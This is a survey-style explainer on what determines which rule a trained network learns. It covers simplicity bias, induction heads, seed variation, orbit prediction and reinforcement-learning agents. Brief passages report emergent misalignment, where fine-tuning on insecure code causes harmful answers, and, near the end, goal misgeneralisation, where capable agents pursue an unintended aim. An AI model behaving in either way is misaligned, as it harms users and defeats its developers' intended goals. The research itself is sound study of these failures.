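The main objection to these theories is that "simple" depends on the architecture and training settings. For example, returning the last number and returning the largest both fit the ascending lists. A recurrent network can return the last number by overwriting its memory at each step, but adding a layer that takes the maximum over all positions makes it easier to return the largest. Description length is also relative, because it depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, but one reader of Furman's essay remarks that this amount matters more when data are scarce.

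*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) confirmed the dependence by repeating the random-weight experiment with 10,000 draws. With ReLUs, one function appeared in more than 10% of the draws, but with an S-shaped activation function and suitably large random weights, no function appeared twice.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared many network designs with random weights. ReLUs, layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activity) and connections that add a layer's input to its output all favoured simple functions. Multiplying activations together, as attention does, favoured complex ones. Width had no effect. A network built to favour neither low nor high frequencies was practically useless, so some bias is necessary, but the usual bias towards simplicity isn't always best. Designs biased towards complexity generalised better on some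 tasks, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that the usual bias makes sharp edges in images hard to represent. Depth and weight decay can also change which rule a network learns for matching parentheses.

Mingard and colleagues reply that their theory addresses why networks with so many weights generalise at all, while the effects of architecture and settings mostly concern how to improve networks that already do. In a 2023 preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, they also accept that simplicity is probably one of many biases. The distinction between the two questions is reasonable, but it doesn't cover which rule a network learns when two rules both pass every held-out test.

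Furman replies that deep learning works across a wide range of optimisers and settings, so these can't be the fundamental reason for its success. That may be true of success in general, but small differences in settings can still determine which of two rules a network learns when both work equally well in training.

Researchers can measure how strongly a particular network design favours simple functions before training it. Teney and colleagues found that the complexity of a design's functions with random weights correlates strongly with their complexity after training. But they add that designs also differ in ways that such measures miss. Efficiency and λ are more specific, but researchers can use them to compare two rules only after finding weights that carry out each one.

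*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory is emerging that will describe important properties and statistics of training, internal representations and performance. Such a theory could predict averages correctly and still not predict what one network will do with the list 8, 3, 5. An engineer could try to forecast that from efficiency by training one network on each rule, using unsorted lists, and comparing the weights the networks need. The forecast would apply only to that design and those settings, and the engineer would need to have thought of both rules already.

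## Changing the training data to change the algorithm

One unsorted list in the training data is enough to rule out "return the last number", but the data's effect on the algorithm is usually harder to predict. Researchers can measure this effect by training copies of one network design on different data and working out which algorithm each copy learns.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A table of probabilities describes the chain completely:

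| Current state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next state in sequences from such chains. They drew *K* random tables before training, each with ten states, and generated new sequences from them throughout training. A larger *K* means more diverse data. The transformers had two layers, each with one attention head and one multilayer perceptron.

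The table varies between sequences, so the network has to use the sequence itself to predict what comes next. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network adapts to its input while its weights stay the same.

A network could generalise by estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone, which works for any chain. Or it could memorise the *K* tables in its weights and use the sequence to recognise the right one, which works for new sequences from the stored chains but fails on a new chain. With either approach, it could count single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which makes four strategies.

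Suppose the sequence so far is A B C A B A B C A, and the memorising network has stored two chains: the one above, and one in which every next state is always equally likely. Ideal versions of the four strategies would then give these probabilities that B comes next:

| Strategy | Method | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalising | Count how often each state has occurred | 33% |
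| Pair generalising | Count what followed earlier As | 67% |
| Single-state memorising | Recognise the chain from how common the states are | 55% |
| Pair memorising | Recognise the chain from the pairs | 80% |

If the sequence came from the chain above, the right answer is 80%. B followed all three earlier As, but the pair-generalising strategy adds one to the count of each possible next state to allow for chance in such a small sample. This gives B four counts out of six, or about 67%. Pair memorising does better because the sequence is over 100 times as likely under the chain above as under the other stored chain, so the network can use the stored 80%.

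Gibson and colleagues compared the networks' outputs with these ideal predictions throughout training. The outputs were nearly always close to one of the four, so the researchers could tell which strategy a network was following at any time and look for a matching circuit.

### Induction heads and task vectors

The circuit for pair generalising is an induction head, which researchers first identified in language models. For the sequence above, it works as follows:

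1. At every position, the attention head in the first layer attends to the position before it and copies the state found there. Each position now holds its own state and the previous one.
2. At the last position, the head in the second layer uses the current state, A, as its query. It matches positions where the copied previous state is A.
3. The head averages the states at the matching positions. These are the states that followed A earlier in the sequence.
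4. Later parts of the network turn this average into probabilities.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | C | A | B | A | B | C | A |
| Copied previous state | – | A | B | C | A | B | A | B | C |
| Match | | yes | | | yes | | yes | | |

All three matching positions contain B, so the network predicts B. Nothing in this procedure depends on which chain produced the sequence.

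The circuit for pair memorising begins in the same way, with each position copying the previous state. The first perceptron then turns each pair into a vector, and the second attention head averages these vectors over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector, because it identifies the chain. The second perceptron combines the task vector with the current state to look up the stored probabilities.

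To test this account, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain, which is good evidence that the vector encodes which chain produced the sequence. The researchers' map of the circuit is incomplete. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the connections they traced did not reproduce the memorising behaviour well on their own, although swapping task vectors still worked.

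Finding a task vector in a network is not enough to show that the network memorises. In a simplified model without an induction head, the same kind of circuit learned to generalise when *K* was very large and the vector could hold about 100 numbers, enough for a whole ten-state table. With few chains, the model memorised even with a vector that large.

### Two thresholds in the number of chains

Every network began with single-state generalising. What it learned next depended on *K*:

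| Number of chains | Order of strategies after single-state generalising |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Single-state memorising, then pair memorising |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Pair generalising, then pair memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | Pair generalising only |

The threshold near 94 results from competition between the induction head and a circuit that memorises the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer when there are more. The circuit that predicts better early in training gets more weight in the output, and gradient descent then improves it faster than the other. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit develops, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

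Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each competitor. Training attention to the previous position at a tenth of its normal rate roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second perceptron the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, which makes memorising easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first change slows the induction head without altering the data or what the network can compute, so its effect is strong evidence that the threshold depends on learning speed. At 94 chains, some random seeds produced an induction head early and others produced none in 50,000 steps.

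The threshold near 7,000 appears to depend on storage. A network with an induction head can still reduce its training loss by memorising, because a stored table is more accurate than an estimate from a short sequence. With enough training, the network therefore switches to pair memorising and loses its ability to predict new chains. The switch takes longer with more chains, and above the threshold the network supposedly can't store the tables well enough to switch.

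This upper threshold is much less certain than the lower one. The figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating how the waiting time grows with *K*, but extrapolating the share of chains that networks memorise gives about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that looks up probabilities cut the limit to about a tenth of its value, while the depth of the part that encodes pairs had little effect on it. The limit therefore seems to come from retrieving the tables rather than recognising the chain.

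Between the thresholds, a test on new chains can mislead researchers about what further training will produce. The network passes the test while it has an induction head but fails it later, even though its training loss has improved and its data still comes from the same source. In ungrokking, by contrast, a network loses a general rule because researchers reduce its training set.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports a transition between memorising the training chains and estimating probabilities from the sequence. The number of chains thus has a regular effect on the algorithm, and researchers can now predict much of that effect for this task. They could chart it so clearly only because they started with a list of the four possible strategies, which nobody has for most tasks, and could calculate what each would predict.

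### What makes an induction head form

Gibson and colleagues also asked why gradient descent finds the induction head at all, since neither of its two steps helps much without the other. The first step copies the previous state, and in the second, a later head matches on the copied states.

Their answer is that two weak regularities in the data slightly favour each step. One is that, averaged over random tables, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so looking at the previous state helps a little in predicting the next one. This regularity starts the induction head's development, though the finished head doesn't use it. When the researchers replaced the second-to-last state in each sequence with a random draw, attention to the previous position grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicted,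 because its growth now depended on progress in matching.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the same question with data closer to ordinary language. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of a large English corpus and controlled two properties of it. Frequency is how often a token appears that has already occurred in the same text. Reliability is how often the token that followed it before then follows it again. The researchers trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations and measured how strongly the best head in each attended to the position an induction head should select, on a scale from 0 to 1. By their fitted formula, this score reaches one half when

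reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The reliability must be about 37% if 10% of tokens are such repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are. But repetition alone was not enough. No induction heads appeared by this measure when the underlying source chose each word without regard to the one before, even with both properties set to 90%.

For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of weight updates before induction heads appear is about

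573,800 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

where *B* is the number of texts in each batch and *C* is their length in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, that comes to about 2,800 updates. Predictions from this kind of formula correlated at 0.986 with the observed times in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and a model's size made no significant difference. An engineer can therefore forecast roughly when this circuit will appear, though only because researchers already knew what to look for.

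### A rule entry that training never shows

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) removed part of a rule from the training answers to see whether a network could infer the missing part. Two-layer transformers had to predict how a row of 101 cells changes, where each cell is 0 or 1. The rule is a three-input XOR, so at each step a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. It has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by ignoring the network's error wherever the right answer depended on that entry.

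Similarity to the other entries is no help. Suppose the hidden entry is 111, for which the right output is 1:

| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| Two | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 |

A method that predicts from similarity gives closer patterns at least as much weight as more distant ones. The three closest patterns are all labelled 0. The three patterns labelled 1 are farther away, so they cannot outweigh the closest three, and 000 is also labelled 0. Gray proves that such a method never gives the right answer a majority of the weight, and that several standard similarity-based methods must give the wrong answer.

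The data still contain indirect evidence about the hidden entry, because its output affects later steps. In this example, the question mark stands for the hidden output:

```
Start             0 0 1 1 1 0 0
Step 1              1 0 ? 0 1
Step 2 if ? is 1      0 1 0
Step 2 if ? is 0      1 0 1
```

Training includes the right answers for all three cells at step 2. A network that guesses 0 for the hidden output but otherwise follows the rule gets all three wrong. Gray therefore trained most of the networks to predict four steps, using each prediction as the input for the next.

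Some networks passed on their predictions as probabilities, such as 0.4, and others rounded them to 0 or 1 first. Gray also tested "Rule D", a more complicated rule that uses five cells and has 32 entries.

| Rule | Entries hidden | Training | Runs that recovered the hidden entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-cell XOR | 1 of 8 | Four steps, probabilities, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 |
| Three-cell XOR | 1 of 8 | Four steps, probabilities, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 |
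| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Four steps, probabilities | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Four steps, rounded | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | One step | 0 of 10 |

The 220-epoch runs cover only the six XOR entries that no network had recovered in 50 epochs. For XOR, a run counted as successful if the network got at least 70% of the hidden positions right.

With only one step, a wrong guess can't cause errors in later cells. On the hidden entries of Rule D, these networks did about as well as always giving the most common answer. Passing on probabilities helps because a small change in the guess at one step slightly changes the error at the next, so gradient descent can adjust the weights in the right direction. Rounding removes small changes. The training method uses an approximate gradient instead, but this seldom worked for Rule D.

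The indirect evidence helps only once the network has learned most of the visible entries, because until then its other mistakes obscure that evidence. In the XOR runs, accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until accuracy elsewhere passed about 85%, then rose sharply. The curve resembles grokking, except that the network can't have memorised the hidden answers first, because it never received them.

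Gray attributes the better results on Rule D to its 24 visible entries, compared with seven for XOR. Hiding more of Rule D supports this, since all ten runs succeeded with 14 entries hidden and none did with 16. But the number of visible entries can't be the whole explanation, because two other three-cell rules had seven visible entries, like XOR, and yielded 41 and 55 successes in 80 runs of 50 epochs. The proof about similarity doesn't cover Rule D, so the XOR runs are the better evidence that a network can do more than compare patterns.

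They do not show that a network can choose correctly when the data leave a rule open. A program that solved the equations linking the cells could work out the hidden outputs in every example from two steps. The XOR networks had enough evidence to identify the missing entry, but many failed to use it.

### Covering every step of a procedure

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, took the more direct approach of including every rule in the training data. They designed a small programming language, MicroPy, whose programs run using a limited set of simple moves, such as looking up a variable or choosing a branch. They trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights on randomly generated, meaningless programs, selected partly to include rare combinations of these moves. None took more than 128 lines to execute.

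The transformer then ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles, without a single wrong token. The longest run took 7,552 lines. An outside procedure deleted finished calculations so that the network had less text to read. The network itself carried out each local move correctly, in programs unlike those it had trained on.

### Easy examples in reinforcement learning

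In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When the reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't specify the steps for reaching that answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analysed which algorithm such training produces.

Their task uses two separate chains, each a fixed sequence of points. The model receives the links of both chains in jumbled order, along with a starting point on one of them. It writes down one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward if that is the chain it started on. A model that moves back and forth along the right chain before reaching its end gets the same reward as one that efficiently follows the links forward.

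Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training favours the efficient algorithm if a fixed share *c* of the examples start close to the end. For chains of *n* points, every step is forward with probability at least 1 − ε after a training time that grows no faster than *n*²/(*c*ε²). This holds for any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

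A simplified case shows why easy examples help a model learn to solve long chains. Suppose an untrained model steps forward 80% of the time and otherwise jumps somewhere at random, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Starting three steps from the rewarded end, it never jumps in 51% of attempts and earns the reward in 76%. Starting thirty steps away, it never jumps in 0.1% of attempts and earns the reward in 50.06%, so earning the reward is almost no evidence that its steps were good. Easy examples teach the model to step forward, which also works on long chains.

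The proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, which must start with a slight preference for forward over backward steps. The researchers also tested the idea with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights, on systems of equations that took up to 15 levels of reasoning. After training only on the hardest problems, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture of only levels 1 to 10 raised it to 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems did not work either.

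Easy examples can also teach the wrong algorithm. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a smaller Qwen model a map with ten branches, each ten points long, and asked it for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never found the path, so it received no reward and learned nothing. Mixing in maps with five branches of five points raised accuracy on the large maps to about 85%.

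Two other kinds of easy map failed. When the easy maps had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches of the large maps before answering. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of links and showed no sign of going back to try another branch. Both times, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the data. Prakash and Buvanesh identified these shortcuts after training by reading the model's written reasoning, whereas Gibson and colleagues could list the possible strategies beforehand.

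## Networks that agree in training and differ on new inputs

Networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. To find out how much these choices matter, researchers train many copies of a network with different seeds and test them on inputs unlike the training data.

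### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning continued the training of each copy from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, with sentence pairs from a large collection, MNLI. On new pairs from this collection, every copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% right, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

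McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs that expose the word-overlap heuristic, the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words:

| Type | First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Heuristic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra phrase | The tourists by the actor called the authors. | The tourists called the authors. | Yes | Yes |
| Swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | No | Yes |
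| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | No | Yes |

Every copy got at least 98% of the extra-phrase pairs right. Accuracy on the swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so most copies largely followed the heuristic, and even the best one had not fully learned to distinguish subject from object. No copy got more than 4% of the passives right. The random choices therefore greatly affected accuracy on the swaps but barely affected it on the passives.

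### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out examples from the training source. Training on the ascending lists is a simple case because the lists fit two rules equally well.

Training data can also conflict with the intended use, which is a different problem from underspecification. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helps predict the diagnosis, so a network has to use it to get the best possible score, and every well-trained copy should have the same fault. With underspecification, a network that learned the intended rule would score as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure selects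 it. Copies can then behave differently on new inputs, and engineers may be able to favour the intended rule without losing accuracy on familiar inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training networks that differed only in the random seed or a similarly arbitrary choice, then running stress tests that each target a particular behaviour. They found underspecification in networks for images, medical scans, language and patient records.

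A network's design may favour the same rule with every seed, so copies can agree even when other rules fit the training data equally well (underspecification). The failure of all 100 BERT copies on passives therefore doesn't show whether the heuristic improves accuracy on MNLI or training merely favours it over rules that would do as well.

### The order of the examples

The order of the training examples alone may change how a network behaves on new inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an image network to classify pairs of squiggles as the same or different. They then tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Across five random seeds, the median accuracy on these sets was between 96.7% and 99.1%, but one of the five networks did much worse on all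 three. Two of five networks with another design, fine-tuned on the characters, also did much worse.

According to Tartaglini and colleagues, all the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the examples were batched. One failure in five runs shows that a network can miss the general rule by bad luck, but it is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to above 70%.

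Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar effect in speech recognition. They fine-tuned a model with about two billion weights on audiobook recordings six times, each with a different random seed. Across the six runs, the share of words the model got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

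The adjustable weights started at the same values in every run, so the seed could affect the results only through the order of the examples and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Without dropout, 78% to 96% of the variation between runs remained in four measures of how unequally the model served different groups of speakers. Ginjala and colleagues suspect that the order of the examples caused this remaining variation, though they did not control for tiny differences in how the processors add up numbers.

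### Data that settles the choice of rule

With some training data, the outcome depends much less on the seed. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on grammar tasks with 50 seeds for each dataset. One task was to put sentences into the present tense. In every training sentence, the answer was the same whether the verb agreed with its subject or with the nearest noun. For example, "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" becomes "My zebra behind the peacock smiles" under both rules. The rules give different answers for test sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", where the verb becomes "smiles" if it agrees with the zebra and "smile" if it agrees with the peacocks.

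All the networks scored perfectly on new sentences of the same kind as the training sentences. The rule they learned depended on the share of training sentences with a clause between subject and verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". When only 5% of the sentences had such a clause, most networks scored below chance on test sentences like the one about the zebra. As the share rose to 50%, most learned to use the subject.

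These extra sentences also fitted both rules, so they did not work by ruling one out. Qin and colleagues attribute their effect to the network having to predict every word, not only the final verb. A clause in the middle of a sentence has its own verb and can vary in length, so nearby words become a poor guide to which subject goes with which verb. Tracking the sentence's structure then helps the network predict words throughout the sentence, and it can use the same information to choose the verb's ending.

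On a second task, forming questions, the researchers also tested the networks repeatedly during training. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed steady, but in some runs accuracy on the sentences that separate the two rules kept fluctuating. When the researchers varied the mixture of sentence types, every run that settled ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy on the separating sentences, so it applied one rule to all of them. More runs failed to settle when the data contained a substantial share of sentences favouring each rule.

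The variety of sentence structures mattered too. In data that favoured the grammatical rule, the researchers varied the number of distinct structures among the sentences that favoured it:

| Distinct structures | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Training is stable, but the rule doesn't extend to unfamiliar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swings during training and differs between seeds |
| 50 or more | Networks reliably learn the grammatical rule |

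The network's behaviour was therefore harder to predict with moderate variety than with very low variety, because the structures were too varied to memorise but not varied enough to make the network settle on a rule.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used 80 seeds for each setting of the question task to examine how accuracy varies across networks. An average accuracy of 70% could mean that every network gets 70% of the sentences right, or that seven in ten networks get every sentence right and the rest get none right. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks trained on the same data scored 100% and some scored 0%.

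Clusters can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to add and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At a certain size, the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of successful networks had mostly been rising gradually, and the jump came when successes began to outnumber failures. Someone who trained one network of each size could easily conclude that smaller ones could not learn the task, when some would have succeeded with a different random seed.

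### Larger models

Copies of larger language models agree more closely with each other on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that copies of a model give to the next token. The copies became more alike early in training, then moved apart. Copies of larger models later converged again, but those of smaller models never did. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. But the BERT copies agreed on ordinary examples too, so agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

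In studies beyond ordinary text, the effect of size is mixed. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Copies of the model with half a billion weights split into two groups, one of which never learned to answer in the required format, while all copies of the model with 1.5 billion weights learned it. In the question task, by contrast, the extra layers created the split between seeds by giving networks the capacity to follow either rule consistently.

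In an older comparison, the larger model varied more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning BERT's base and large versions 1,000 times each on one task. After correction for the limited size of the test set, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one, even though the test examples came from the same source as the training data.

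More recent models still vary between seeds. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights differed greatly between seeds on some benchmarks, even when they were trained on the same data in the same order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a 35-billion-weight model was fine-tuned to reason in Greek, changing the seed made more difference than any change to the data or training recipe. The share of responses that lacked the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across three seeds. Yet all three copies always reasoned in Greek and at about the same length, so some of a model's behaviours can be predictable even when others vary widely between seeds.

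Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with a speech model of about eight billion weights. Three runs differed by at most 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The Common Voice gap was 8.57 points in the earlier experiment, but part of the decrease is due to the smaller number of runs. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as before, the gap between the highest and lowest of three runs should average about 5.7 points. The larger model probably varied less between runs, but three runs are too few to be sure.

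Models trained with different random seeds can behave consistently on new inputs and still be harmful. Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently across seeds in only two of them. The consistent cases were concentrated among the largest models.

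As of late 2026, there is good evidence that size makes models more alike on ordinary text, but there is no general rule for unfamiliar inputs. Few researchers can afford to train many copies of a large model from scratch, so most of the evidence for larger models comes from fine-tuning copies that share the same pretrained weights. This evidence may understate how much independently trained models would differ.

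### From a spread of scores to a mechanism

If 80 networks split between two rules, an engineer can estimate the odds that the next one will learn each rule. Finding out which one it has learned still requires testing it on sentences for which the rules give different answers. Even then, the score alone does not identify the mechanism. A BERT copy that gets every swap wrong may be checking for shared words or relying on some other similarity between the sentences.

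*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes earlier work by Juneja and colleagues on the 100 BERT copies. They found that the copies that did well on word-overlap pairs and those that did badly occupy separate basins, which are regions of low loss. To move from one basin to another, the weights have to pass through settings that do worse on the training task. This suggests that the groups differ in kind, though it doesn't show what steps either group follows.

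In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether differences in networks' internal activity on familiar inputs predict differences in their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Within each of several groups of networks, including McCoy's copies, they compared networks with the group's best performer. Standard similarity measures sometimes predicted the gap in accuracy, but in one set of comparisons none did significantly better than chance. Two networks can therefore be about as similar internally as any other pair and still behave differently on new inputs.

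### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a single network had learned by giving it related tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of the planets and their sun from their past positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

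Newton's laws would allow such predictions, but so would Kepler's older description of orbits as ellipses. To find out whether the network had learned Newton's laws, Vafa and colleagues tested what it learned from a small amount of new data:

1. They created 100 small datasets in which the right answers were simple functions of the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
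2. They fine-tuned the transformer separately on each dataset.
3. They checked whether it then gave related answers for orbits with similar states, as a model that used those states would.

The model often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched the predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and none was Newton's. When the predictions came from a comparison model that received the true states, the program found the correct law every time.

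Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer uses piecemeal heuristics. The failure is good evidence that a transformer can predict orbits accurately without learning useful information about forces. The five formulas are weaker evidence that the transformer applies five different laws, because a search program will return some formula even when the predictions follow no simple law.

A network might also represent a law without using it in this test. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in whatever way quickly lowers the error on the new task, which need not involve a quantity the network already computes. Vafa and colleagues say that their method examines how a model learns, not what its internal activity encodes. To settle the question, researchers would have to look for a representation of the force inside the original network and check whether changing that representation alters the predicted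 orbit.

The force task also depends on a planet's mass, which its orbit barely reveals. A light planet and a heavier one that start at the same place with the same velocity follow almost the same path around a sun, but the force on the heavier one is greater. The transformer hardly needed a planet's mass to predict its orbit, whereas the comparison model received the mass directly. Predicting acceleration, which hardly depends on the planet's own mass, would be a fairer test of whether the transformer had learned how gravity works.

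*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer can learn a force-based method under other conditions, when researchers encourage smooth and stable predictions and give the network only a few recent positions. With a longer history, the network instead learned a Keplerian method based on the shape of the orbit, probably because a long series of past positions is enough to fit an ellipse. A network given only the last few positions has to calculate how the planet's motion is changing.

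## Trained agents in new environments

Reinforcement learning can train a network to act, for example to play a video game. The network, called an agent, receives the current screen and chooses a move, which affects the next screen. Programmers write a reward, a rule that gives points for certain events, and training adjusts the weights so that the agent earns more points. The agent's policy is the rule that its weights encode for choosing moves. Rewards can fail to determine a single policy, just as examples can fail to determine a single rule, because two policies may earn the same points in every training level but act differently in a new one.

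### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing whether agents can play levels they were not trained on. The agent's character starts at the far left of the level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where running to the end always led to the coin, then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

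The share of coins collected doesn't show this clearly, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and kept running when it missed. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

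A little variety in training greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often in the tests, and randomising its position in more levels helped further. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins throughout the level.

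Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within regions of different sizes around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't looking for it, but not what it is doing instead. The coin had always lain beside the end wall, so the agent could have learned to go to the wall or simply to go right. To separate these, the researchers made the wall permeable:

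| Environment | If the aim is the coin | If the aim is the wall | If the aim is to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Permeable end wall | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes through the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. A new environment can reveal which aim an agent has learned only if the candidate aims lead to different behaviour there.

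The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall, while the policy had learned to go right.

### Losing a skill or using it for another aim

An agent trained to collect a coin can fail in a new level by losing some of its skill and falling into the lava. It can also keep its skill but use it to pursue a different goal, avoiding the lava and running past the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong aim can do more harm than an incompetent one.

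Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the substitute aim only roughly matches the intended one in training. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

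To make the distinction precise, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for some square, or it was following an arbitrary policy with no goal. They calculated how probable the path would be under each explanation, averaging the first over all possible squares. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 6.7% for an agent that had memorised a sequence of moves and got stuck after starting from a new square.

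This calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it requires a list of possible goals. It also uses only behaviour, and a path can look goal-directed even if nothing inside the network represents a goal.

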